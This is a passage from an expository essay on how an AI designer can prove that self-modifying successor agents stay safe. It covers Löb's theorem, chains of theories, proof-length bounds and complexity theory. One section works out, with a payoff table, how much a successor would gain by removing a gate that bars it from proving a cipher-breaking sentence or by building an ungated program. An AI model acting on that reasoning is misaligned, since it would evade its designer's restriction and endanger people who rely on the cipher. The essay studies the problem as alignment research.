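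T can even have false axioms. For example, suppose PA is consistent and T is PA plus ¬Con(PA), the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Any program that T proves good is still good.

The same theory is unreliable about what will eventually happen. Suppose a program searches PA for a contradiction and rings a bell if it finds one. PA with ¬Con(PA) proves that the bell will ring. If PA is consistent, the bell will never ring, but no step of the search exposes the mistake, because each step leaves open the possibility that the bell will ring later. So a designer who wants her successor to eventually do something must trust its theory to be more than consistent.

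*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) extends earlier results on how much of this trust is possible in an infinite chain. Call a theory *1-consistent* if it proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes a test that a machine can finish". Call it *2-consistent* if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number m such that every number n passes such a test on m and n". The table applies the earlier results to what a designer might want. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay proved the result used in the first row, and the results used in the other two come from a paper by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh.

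| What the designer wants | What the successor's theory must be | Can each theory in an infinite chain prove this of the next? |
|---|---|---|
| The successor never writes φ. | Consistent | Yes, even if every theory in the chain proves only true sentences |
| The successor writes ψ at some step. | 1-consistent | Yes, with theories that are all 1-consistent |
| After some step, the successor never writes φ again. | 2-consistent | No, if the theories are 2-consistent and a machine can list them |

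The button in the derivation belongs in the last row. Agent n presses it only if every candidate proof fails, so "some agent presses the button" means that there is an n for which every number passes a test. Łełyk and Walsh show that, for some ways of encoding the chain in arithmetic, 2-consistent chains exist if no machine has to be able to list them. No program could work its way down such a chain.

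For the program B, which accepts whatever T proves good, consistency is exactly what matters. The five steps above show that good(B) implies Con(T). Conversely, T can carry out the argument about finite chains, which shows that if T is consistent, B accepts only good programs. T therefore proves

good(B) ↔ Con(T).

This equivalence is a short derivation from Payor's set-up, not a result in the post. It means a theory can approve B exactly when it can prove T consistent.

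### A descending chain of true theories

Fallenstein's note, which describes joint work with Paul Christiano, uses this weaker requirement to build an infinite chain without false theorems. In the new sequence, T–n is PA plus one axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T–(n+1) is consistent.

Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, without end. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a circular definition.

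If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction in it. For any particular n, PA can prove that n does not code such a proof, because checking n takes only a finite computation. T–n can therefore prove the condition in its axiom, and from that it proves Con(T–(n+1)).

The theories must also be consistent. Fallenstein reasons in ZFC and supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest n then codes a contradiction. The condition in T–n's axiom is false, so T–n proves nothing beyond PA. T–(n−1) is therefore PA with Con(PA), and each earlier theory, back to T–0, adds to PA the consistency of the next one. ZFC proves all of these theories consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T–0 is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T–0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

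If T–0 were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So if ZFC is consistent, T–0 is too. The other theories are also consistent, because if T–(n+1) were inconsistent, T–n would prove both that T–(n+1) is consistent and that it is not. The added axioms are then all true.

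Let B–n be the program that bars φ and accepts whatever T–n proves good. T–n proves T–(n+1) consistent, so by the equivalence above it also proves B–(n+1) good. B–0 can therefore accept B–1, B–1 can accept B–2, and so on indefinitely. A designer who reasons in ZFC can also start the chain, because ZFC can formalise the whole argument, including its use of Gödel's theorem, and so proves that T–0 is consistent and B–0 is good.

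Each theory is weaker than the one before it, since T–n proves Con(T–(n+1)) and T–(n+1) does not, but the loss is small. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, a kind of infinite number. Fallenstein points out that this ordinal never rises along the chain, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so it eventually stops changing.

A more awkward drawback is that B–n still rejects an exact copy of itself, so every generation has to move to a theory with a higher number, even if it changes nothing else. PA also cannot prove that each theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with showing that this is unavoidable. A computable chain of true theories in which each proves the next consistent can exist, but PA cannot prove that any listable chain of consistent theories has this property. Each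 agent therefore has to inspect its own number n and approve its own successor. Łełyk and Walsh also remark that such chains generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it is hard to define one using only natural theories. The condition about ZFC is a good example of such a trick, since it has nothing to do with ciphers or gates.

### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein also proposed a way to keep the same theory in every generation, known as *parametric polymorphism*. An agent proves that its successor is safe for κ steps rather than forever, where κ is a number the theory leaves unspecified. The idea first appeared in the post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The original proof had an error, and Fallenstein then posted a new one.

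Let safe(k, X) mean that X is clean and that no chain of at most k acceptances leads from X to a program that writes φ. So safe(0, X) means just that X is clean, and X is good if safe(k, X) holds for every k. Now add the constant κ to the language of PA. For every formula C(κ), which may also mention particular programs, add the axiom:

If this theory proves C(κ), and κ > 0, then C(κ − 1).

We call the result P. Given a proof of C(κ), the soundness schema would let P infer C(κ), whereas P's axiom lets it infer C(κ − 1).

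Let K be a program that bars φ and accepts Y exactly when P proves safe(κ, Y). P can prove safe(κ, K) as follows:

1. If κ = 0, the claim is only that K never writes φ, which follows from its gate.
2. If κ > 0, suppose K accepts Y. Then P proves safe(κ, Y), and the new axiom gives safe(κ − 1, Y).
3. So everything K accepts is safe for κ − 1 steps, and K is safe for κ steps.

K therefore accepts itself. It can also accept a program with a different gate if P can prove that program safe for κ steps.

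Löb's theorem is not a problem here. If C is a contradiction, the new axiom implies that P is consistent if κ > 0, but P does not prove that κ > 0. If the axioms of PA are true, those of P are true for every value of κ, by induction. The new axioms hold trivially when κ is 0. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, so are all the theorems of P, which makes the new axioms true when κ is n + 1. Every program that K accepts is therefore safe for any number of steps, so it is good.

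The designer can reach this conclusion, but K cannot. If P proved that K is safe for *every* number of steps, it would have proved good(K), and therefore its own consistency, which P cannot prove if it is consistent. So each agent approves its successor for a number of steps that the agent cannot specify, and someone outside the system who trusts P has to conclude that the successor is safe for every number of steps.

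The 2017 post has a related rule that needs no new constant. X accepts Y if PA proves that for every n, if X cannot lose in n steps, then neither can Y. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X trivially accepts itself. X cannot lose in one step, so if PA's theorems are true, nothing it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and the same argument extends to any number of steps.

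Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a different technique, *model polymorphism*, in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. This technique also counts the updates for which a system is safe, but it does not use the constant κ or the axioms of P. They construct a model of the logic inside the logic itself. Anything provable is true in every model, including this one, and their software proves that truth in the model matches truth outside it. The construction assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which goes beyond the axioms of the logic. The logic inside the model cannot use that assumption again, so a second round of trust needs a second, larger cardinal.

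In their operating-system example, the system installs a version v only if it has a proof of the sentence "for every t, if there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates". By their theorem, such a proof implies that if there are t + 1 of these cardinals, then v is safe for t updates. Installing v is itself an update, and the extra cardinal accounts for it. So if there are t + 1 cardinals, a system that installs only such versions is safe for t + 1 updates, which has the same form as the sentence the system requires for v.

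To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, the designer has to assume that t nested cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain a model of this assumption from a *Mahlo cardinal*, an infinity so large that it has as many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, but this is a very strong assumption to make just to keep one sentence out of memory. The method covers any safety property that the designer can state without referring to the model, whereas a ban on φ needs only consistency.

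Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system to later work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation raised difficulties earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. Fallenstein took this as a warning that people who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering will be hard.

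### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's remedy changes what B has to prove. As he diagnoses the problem, B looks for one proof of fixed length which shows that all later proofs, however long, are trustworthy. It would be enough to prove that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof at that time that it is safe. Payor notes that someone called Giles had the idea thirteen years earlier. The new notion of goodness is

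good\*(X) ↔ clean(X) and, for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good\*(Y).

The only change on the right is the □. Since good\* now refers to itself only inside the provability predicate, the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies this line. A commenter worried that many formulas might satisfy it, so that an agent would trust copies of itself but not agents that had chosen another formula. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

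Let B\* be the program that bars φ and accepts Y exactly when T proves good\*(Y). To prove good\*(B\*), T has to show that B\* is clean, which follows from its gate, and that

for every Y, if □good\*(Y), then □good\*(Y).

This is trivially true, so B\* accepts itself. Payor also shows that B\* accepts every program that B accepts, and that it accepts B, although B does not accept itself.

B\* is still too strict. It would accept a program that accepts Y when T proves that a *proof exists* of good\*(Y) only if T proved □□good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y) for every Y. If Y is the program D, which writes φ, Löb's theorem then implies that T proves □good\*(D), and hence its own inconsistency. Payor considers the construction brittle for this reason. It works because the extra □ comes just before another search for proofs, and B\* still has no general trust in its own theory.

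T's proof of good\*(B\*) also establishes less than the mathematician wants. It shows that each program B\* accepts will have a proof of good\*, but she cares about whether φ ever appears. Payor closes this gap by assuming that T is sound. The following derivation, which is not in the post, shows that assuming consistency would not be enough.

Let T be PA with ¬Con(PA). T is consistent if PA is, but it proves that T is inconsistent and therefore that every sentence has a proof in T. So T proves that every program meets the requirement about successors in good\*. Suppose a program Y writes nothing and accepts everything. T proves good\*(Y), so B\* accepts Y, Y accepts D, and D writes φ. The original program B, using the same flawed theory, would reject Y, because good(Y) is a false universal sentence and a consistent theory cannot prove it.

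If T is 1-consistent, this cannot happen. Suppose B\* accepts Y. Then T proves that Y is clean, and since T is consistent, Y is clean. If Y accepts Z, T can verify that it does, so T proves that good\*(Z) has a proof. A 1-consistent theory proves such claims only when they are true, so T does prove good\*(Z), and the same reasoning applies to Z and to every program after it. Payor's program can therefore approve itself where B cannot, but the designer has to assume more about T. If she believes that the axioms of PA are true, she already believes that PA is 1-consistent, so she doesn't need a new assumption.

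### Consistency still has to come from outside

Because the ban on φ is a "never" claim, the mathematician can avoid the procrastination paradox and doesn't have to believe everything T proves. For B, she needs only Con(T). But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

She may accept T's consistency anyway because she believes T's axioms. She can then add Con(T) to T, prove that B is good, and switch it on. But B has only T, so it will refuse to build another B. If she gives B the stronger theory too, she must assume that theory is consistent to approve B.

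If T were inconsistent, it would prove that D is good. B would accept D as soon as its search found a proof, and the checker would pass every line of it. A better searcher would find the proof sooner. The exact-copy program E would still reject D, because D's text does not contain the gate.

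## What verification costs when the successor's running time is limited

Consistency is a claim about proofs of every length, but the successor will write only a limited number of symbols before the mathematician switches it off. Suppose it has no gate and writes at most n symbols. Each line in its memory is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so if φ ever appeared, the memory up to that point would be a proof of φ in S with at most n symbols. She therefore needs to establish only that S has no proof of φ that short. If S includes T, Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof that S never yields φ, but it does not rule out a proof of this weaker claim. A machine can always settle the weaker claim by listing every string of up to n symbols and checking whether any is a proof of φ in S.

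### The cost of listing

*Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent* (2017), a post on a complexity theory blog, explains that a machine can check one string of n bits in time nearly proportional to n, but the time needed to check every string of up to n bits grows exponentially. For n = 20 there are about two million strings, which a computer can check in seconds. For n = 100 there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which would take about 80,000 years to check at a billion billion per second. Yet 100 bits is only a dozen typed characters, too few for a proof of anything interesting. The post is about strings of a million bits, enough for every proof that most people will ever write or read. The number of strings of that length has more than 300,000 digits.

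Listing the candidate proofs would also give the designer any short proof of φ that exists. She would prefer an argument that rules out all the candidates at once.

### What a theory can prove about its own short proofs

Logicians have studied the case where the forbidden result is a contradiction. For a formal theory T, let Con(T, n) be the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction that is at most n symbols long". This sentence is short because writing n takes only about log n digits. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of these sentences of *polynomial* length, meaning a length that stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

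Friedman also proved a lower bound by keeping track of proof lengths in Gödel's argument. Let v(m) be the number of symbols T needs to verify a proof of m symbols.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "D has no T-proof of at most m symbols".
2. If D had such a proof, T could verify it and so refute D. T would then contain a contradiction of about v(m) symbols.
3. T can carry out step 2 in very few symbols. So T has a short proof that Con(T, v(m)) implies D.
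4. If T is consistent, every proof of D has more than m symbols. A proof of Con(T, v(m)) must therefore have nearly m symbols or more, since otherwise step 3 would turn it into a proof of D that is too short.

If verifying a proof of m symbols takes about m² symbols, setting n = m² shows that a proof of Con(T, n) needs at least about n^(1/2) symbols. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, recalls that the 1979 version used the verification step twice and so reached only n^(1/4). Friedman now expects verification to take little more than m symbols, which would bring the bound close to n. Pavel Pudlák had already proved such a bound in 1987, n/(log n)² up to a constant factor, for proofs in which an object can be named once its existence is proved.

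Pudlák answered Friedman's question in 1986 by showing that many theories, including PA and ZFC, have polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n). Although T cannot define truth for all its sentences, it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. T proves that the axioms within this limit are true and that the rules of proof preserve truth. It then proves that every line of a proof is true for proofs of length 1, length 2, and so on up to n. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof of n symbols contains it. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) gives the details and explains how to reduce the length to a constant times n for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code sequences.

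Each n needs its own definition of truth, so these proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(T). *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that a fast program can write out the proof for any given n, and that even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. T therefore proves that, for every n, Con(T, n) has a proof. T would need the soundness schema to conclude that Con(T, n) holds for every n.

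A successor that writes a million symbols a second for a year produces about 3 × 10¹³ symbols. If the constant factors in the two best bounds were close to one, the shortest proof of Con(T, n) for this n would have between 16 billion and 30 trillion symbols, so it could be as long as everything the successor writes. Nobody knows the real constants, and Friedman considers finding concrete numbers for realistic systems an important research problem.

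Such a proof would add little for a human designer who believes T's axioms, since she already believes Con(T, n) for every n. But a machine designer that acts only on proofs in T cannot prove Con(T), though it can prove Con(T, n) for any given n.

### Forbidden results that would yield a contradiction

Suppose the successor shares the designer's axioms, and T refutes φ in k symbols. Combining that refutation with a proof of φ of at most n symbols would give a contradiction of at most roughly n + k symbols. Adding a few lines to Pudlák's proof that T has no contradiction within that length therefore shows that T has no proof of φ of at most n symbols.

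She might want this assurance if a false result would be dangerous. For example, she may know that a chemical plant's control program can fail, and want to be sure her successor never certifies it as safe. But the cipher sentence needs no ban if it is false, and the results people want to suppress are usually true.

The method also works for a few sentences that T does not refute. If φ is Con(T), the steps of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem turn any proof of φ into a contradiction that is only polynomially longer. If φ is ¬CH, Gödel's minimal universe of sets provides a similar conversion for ZFC. But no conversion can exist if T is consistent and proves φ, and the mathematician does not know whether T proves φ.

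A time limit also helps with the program B, which bars φ and accepts a successor Y when T proves that Y is good. T cannot prove that B is good without proving Con(T). But suppose that B and all its descendants together run for at most n steps. If φ appeared in that time, B would have found a proof of at most n symbols that some successor was good, and the record of the run would give T a polynomial-length proof that the same successor was not good. T would then have a polynomial-length proof of a contradiction, but T can prove, also in polynomial length, that no such proof exists. So T can prove that B is safe for n steps, and a machine designer that reasons in T could switch B on for a limited period. This argument is a short derivation from Pudlák's theorem.

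### Certifying absence for every sentence

For an arbitrary φ, the designer would need a general method for showing that no short proof exists. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that such a method exists. A yes-or-no problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no answer has one.

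Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer* gives an example of how much harder it can be to prove that a route is the shortest than to check its length. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, but researchers took until May 2004 to prove that no shorter trip existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

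Deciding whether φ has a T-proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, because the proof is the certificate. Running time here is measured against n itself, not the number of digits in n. The problem is also *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For any puzzle in NP, let φ be the sentence "this puzzle has a solution". If there is a solution, T has a polynomial-length proof that presents and checks it. Pudlák shows that even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, can do this. If there is no solution, a consistent T does not prove φ, because T can refute φ by checking the finitely many candidates. A fast method for deciding which sentences have short proofs would therefore also decide which puzzles have solutions.

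Suppose every sentence without a short proof had a short certificate showing that it has none. Every unsolvable puzzle would then have a short certificate that it is unsolvable, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved a related result in 1979: propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", has a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all its laws exactly when NP = coNP.

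This result concerns methods that must work for every sentence, so individual cases can still be easy. The mathematician has only one φ, and there could be a clever short argument that it has no proof within her limit.

### A successor with stronger axioms

If the successor's theory S is stronger than T, verification may require a long proof whatever φ is. A proof of a contradiction in S could be extended to a proof of φ with a few more symbols. So if T proves that S has no proof of φ within n symbols, T can prove in a few more steps that S has no proof of a contradiction within slightly fewer symbols. A certificate for φ therefore cannot be much shorter than T's shortest proof of Con(S, n).

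Con(S, n) is the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. When it is true, T can prove it by listing and checking every candidate proof, but the resulting proof is exponentially long in n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, conjectures that for every T there is an S for which T has no polynomial-length proofs of these sentences. A stronger version of the conjecture extends this to every S that proves Con(T), the simplest being T + Con(T). If the stronger version is true, a predecessor who reasons in T has no polynomial-length certificates for a successor that reasons in T + Con(T), whatever result she forbids it to prove.

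*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only some weak theory and wants to know that Peano arithmetic has no short contradiction. Any proof the sceptic could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof.

Certifying a stronger theory does not always require long proofs. Pavel Hrubeš used a self-referential sentence to build a stronger theory whose finite consistency the weaker theory can still prove in polynomial length. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a more natural example, in which the successor's theory is PA plus a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA does not prove.

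| Successor's theory S | Length of T's shortest proofs of Con(S, n) |
|---|---|
| Weak enough that T proves Con(S) | About log n, since the general statement covers each n |
| T itself | At least n^ε for some ε > 0, and at most polynomial for PA and ZFC |
| PA plus its slow consistency statement, where T is PA | At most polynomial |
| T + Con(T) | At most exponential; Pudlák conjectures that it is not polynomial |

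In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pudlák connected the weaker version of the conjecture to an open problem about propositional logic. A formula is a *tautology* if it is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. A proof system for tautologies is *optimal* if no other system has proofs that are more than polynomially shorter. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) states their result that an optimal system exists exactly when a single theory has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every other theory.

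If T had polynomial-length proofs of Con(S, n) for every consistent S, its proofs of tautologies would be at most polynomially longer than those of any other proof system Q. This is the direction of the argument that matters to the designer. Let S be T plus the axiom that Q proves only tautologies. If Q has a short proof of a formula τ, then S has a short proof that τ is a tautology. If some assignment made τ false, S would also have a short proof of that, and so a short proof of a contradiction. But T has a short proof that S has no such proof, so T has a short proof that τ is a tautology.

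The same reasoning applies to the cipher. If S proves φ and T has polynomial-length proofs of S's finite consistency, then for each key length T has a polynomial-length proof that the program breaks every key of that length. This is the bounded form of the earlier result that a designer who proves Con(S) can prove every universal sentence that S proves. The successor's proofs could still be shorter than the designer's, but only by a polynomial factor. So if a successor's stronger axioms shorten proofs of this kind by more than a polynomial factor, its designer cannot have polynomial-length proofs of its finite consistency.

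### The open problems in December 2026

Pudlák has no formal evidence for the conjecture and bases it on the analogy with Gödel's theorem. Proving it would be very hard, because it implies that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. If NP equalled coNP, every true sentence of the form Con(S, n) would have a short certificate. A theory could then include all such sentences as axioms, each padded with its certificate so that a machine could recognise it quickly. That one theory would have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of every consistent theory, which the conjecture rules out.

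Eurasia Review notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists P versus NP as unsolved, so nobody has proved NP ≠ coNP or Pudlák's conjecture either. But AI systems have settled several related questions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the new algorithm takes *subexponential* time, which grows more slowly than any exponential, and can also count the solutions.

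A designer can translate "φ has a proof of n bits" into a 3-SAT problem, so she can no longer assume that searching for the proof must take exponential time in the number of variables. But the translation uses more than n variables, which reduces or cancels the time saved. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the 3-SAT algorithm needs so much hardware that it has little practical effect for now.

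Other results concern what computers cannot do quickly. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that does not imply it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. A day later, an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication included a proof that any circuit that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some constant a > 0. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Separating P from NP this way would require proving that some problem in NP needs circuits that outgrow every power of n.

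A proof of P ≠ NP would leave Pudlák's conjecture open, since the conjecture is at least as strong as NP ≠ coNP. Such a proof would show that no polynomial-time method can tell, for every sentence, whether a short proof exists, but it would not rule out short certificates that a sentence has no short proof.

### How close checking comes to deriving

Suppose the designer had a device that could determine, for any sentence and any n, whether the sentence has a proof in T of at most n bits. If it answered yes for φ, she would know that φ was provable, and if she trusted T she would believe φ. She could also use the device to find a proof one bit at a time. She would first ask whether φ has a proof of at most n bits that begins with 0. If not, the proof must begin with 1. She would find each later bit the same way, so about n questions would give her the whole proof. The device accepts only questions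 about whether a sentence has a short proof, but that problem is NP-complete, so she could translate each of her questions into that form.

A general method of checking can therefore be faster than deriving by at most a polynomial factor. Both have polynomial-time methods that work for every sentence if P = NP, and neither does otherwise. The designer can do better only when she knows something special about φ, such as a refutation of it.

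The designer could also have a more powerful prover convince her that φ has no short proof. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited time asks a prover randomly chosen questions and becomes almost certain whether a claim is true. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that this method can establish that a puzzle has no solution, even if no short written certificate exists. But their prover has to count solutions to large puzzles, which is at least as hard as finding one. To check that her successor will not find φ, the designer would therefore have to build a reasoner able to find it.

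The gate avoids this computation because it never has to determine whether φ has a proof. The computation needed for its comparisons grows only in proportion to how much the successor submits.

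## Giving the successor a reason to keep the restriction

The gate protects the mathematician only while `propose` cannot change it. A more capable successor might find a way to change it, or build a second program without a gate. If it can do either, it will keep the restriction only if it prefers to, which depends on what it would gain by learning whether φ is true.

### What knowing φ is worth

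In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a 1954 book by Leonard Savage and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

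For each answer e that the agent might learn and each option j, let g(e, j) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of j given e. An agent that chooses now must pick one option for all answers, so its highest possible expected utility is maxⱼ Σₑ g(e, j). An agent that learns the answer first can pick the best option for each answer, which gives an expected utility of Σₑ maxⱼ g(e, j). The second value is never smaller, because the agent could still pick the same option every time, and it is larger unless one option is best for every answer.

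This example applies the theorem to the mathematician's successor and does not come from the literature. The successor must choose between two projects. Project A yields 10 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and project B yields 6 either way. The successor assigns φ a probability of one half, and without the gate it could determine whether φ is true without losing anything.

| Plan | Payoff if φ is true | Payoff if φ is false | Expected utility |
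|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A without knowing | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Choose B without knowing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Find out, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Without knowing, the best it can do is 6. Knowing is worth 8, so it gains 2 by removing the gate.

Good's proof is about observations, whereas the successor would learn φ by thinking. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem extends to pure thought if the agent regards the thinking as a genuine way of learning. That is, the agent's current probability for a sentence, given that it will end up assigning the sentence a probability of 0.9, must be 0.9. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) also extends the value of information to computation, and finds that even buying a faster computer can raise expected utility.

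### Setting a penalty

The designer could add a penalty for finding out about φ to the successor's utility function. In the example, a penalty below 2 fails, because finding out would still be worth more than 6. If the penalty applies only when the successor proves φ, not when it refutes φ, the successor expects it to apply only half the time, so the penalty must exceed 4.

The required penalty also depends on the successor's probability for φ. If that probability is p, finding out is worth 6 + 4p, and not finding out is worth 6 or 10p, whichever is larger. The gain from finding out peaks at 2.4, when p = 0.6. A penalty of 2.1 on finding out would therefore be enough at first, but not if the successor came across modest evidence for φ.

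If both projects are worth a thousand times as much, the gain at p = 0.5 is 2,000. The gain is the same for a thousand separate choices at the original stakes, since one proof of φ would serve for all of them. To set a fixed penalty, the designer has to forecast the total value of everything the successor might ever do with φ, which she cannot do for a reasoner smarter than she is.

An absolute prohibition removes the need for the forecast. The successor would rank outcomes first by whether it has derived φ, and consider payoffs only to break ties. But any search for proofs has some chance of producing φ. A successor that put minimising this chance first would turn down a project worth a million if it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of yielding φ, and would probably stop proving theorems. The designer could tell it to ignore chances below one in a million, but a million independent risks just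 under that threshold would together give about a 63% chance of deriving φ.

An absolute prohibition would be more practical if it covered only one identifiable act, changing the gate. The successor can tell whether an edit would change the gate's text, but often not whether a line of thought will lead to φ. Like the rule that accepts only exact copies, this prohibition rules out repairs, and it does not stop the successor from deriving φ in its working space or building a program without a gate.

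### Reasons to refuse free information

The designer might not need a penalty if Good's theorem had suitable exceptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several requirements, including that the agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. This requirement often fails in games against other players, where extra information can lower expected utility.

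Skyrms describes an exception involving a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds $1,000,000 only if an experimenter has predicted that the agent will take the opaque box alone. An *evidential* decision theorist, who judges an act by what it indicates about the world as well as what it causes, takes only the opaque box. Such an agent would refuse a free look inside the opaque box, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and being an agent who takes both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. This exception doesn't help the mathematician. Choosing project A is no evidence about whether φ is true, so even an evidential successor would want to know.

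The philosopher Sven Neth points out that Good also assumes the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. If the agent isn't certain, rationality can require it to refuse free and relevant information. A successor that doubted its own future reasoning might therefore leave φ alone. But it would have the same doubts about every other subject, including the number theory the mathematician built it to learn.

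Wheeler reports the traditional Bayesian view that the supposed exceptions are cases where learning has a hidden downside. The mathematician has such a downside in mind, because other people might copy a proof of φ and break the cipher. If the successor also cares about the people who rely on the cipher, it will take this harm into account without an artificial penalty. The harm also grows with the importance of what the cipher protects, so she doesn't have to set its size in advance. But a successor that is confident it can keep the proof secret will expect little harm from deriving φ and may derive it anyway.

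*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a general version of Good's theorem and remarks that it can equally be read as showing that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. The designer wants her successor to have this trust so that it will approve later versions that reason better. But the same argument gives the successor a reason to become the version that knows whether φ is true.

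### How probabilities avoid Löb's theorem

Even if the successor values the restriction now, it might later edit its values or build something with different ones. Chains of agents that approve each other by proof run into the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* explains why an agent that reasons with probabilities does not necessarily run into it.

Under a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, a reasoner that can prove "if I give A a probability of at least 0.9, then A is true" would also be able to prove A. Armstrong gives a counterexample. Let A be 0 = 1. The reasoner can refute this, so it can prove that it gives ¬A a probability of at least 0.99. If it also knows that the probabilities of A and ¬A add up to 1, it can prove that it gives A at most 0.01. It can therefore prove that the condition "I give A at least 0.9" is false. Since a false condition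 implies anything, the reasoner can prove the conditional even though it refutes A.

The proof of Löb's theorem fails for a probabilistic reasoner at rule 3, which says that if a sentence has a proof, then it provably has one, because the reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately. If it gives a sentence 0.9, it can be nearly certain that it gives the sentence more than 0.8999, or more than 0.899999, but it can't remove the margin entirely. The self-referential sentence L in Löb's proof depends on an exact threshold. With the margin, the required step holds only for probabilities slightly above that threshold, so the argument can't go on to prove L.

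Armstrong concludes that identical probabilistic systems can trust each other within an arbitrarily small error. The total error can also stay small along a chain of successors. If the first link allows an error of 1% and each later link allows half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. However, the original work on such reasoners proved only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, and nobody could feasibly compute it.

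### Agents with no wish to edit themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this freedom from Löb's theorem to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the flip, a commitment to pay had an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), so a UDT agent pays. Because it already acts as it would have committed to act, it should not need to bind or rewrite itself.

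In the model, a *policy* assigns an action to every observation, and observations include the agent's memory. Some actions edit the policy. For every policy that includes such edits, there is one without them that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron has a counterpart that only pretends to solder but from then on behaves as the rewired robot would.

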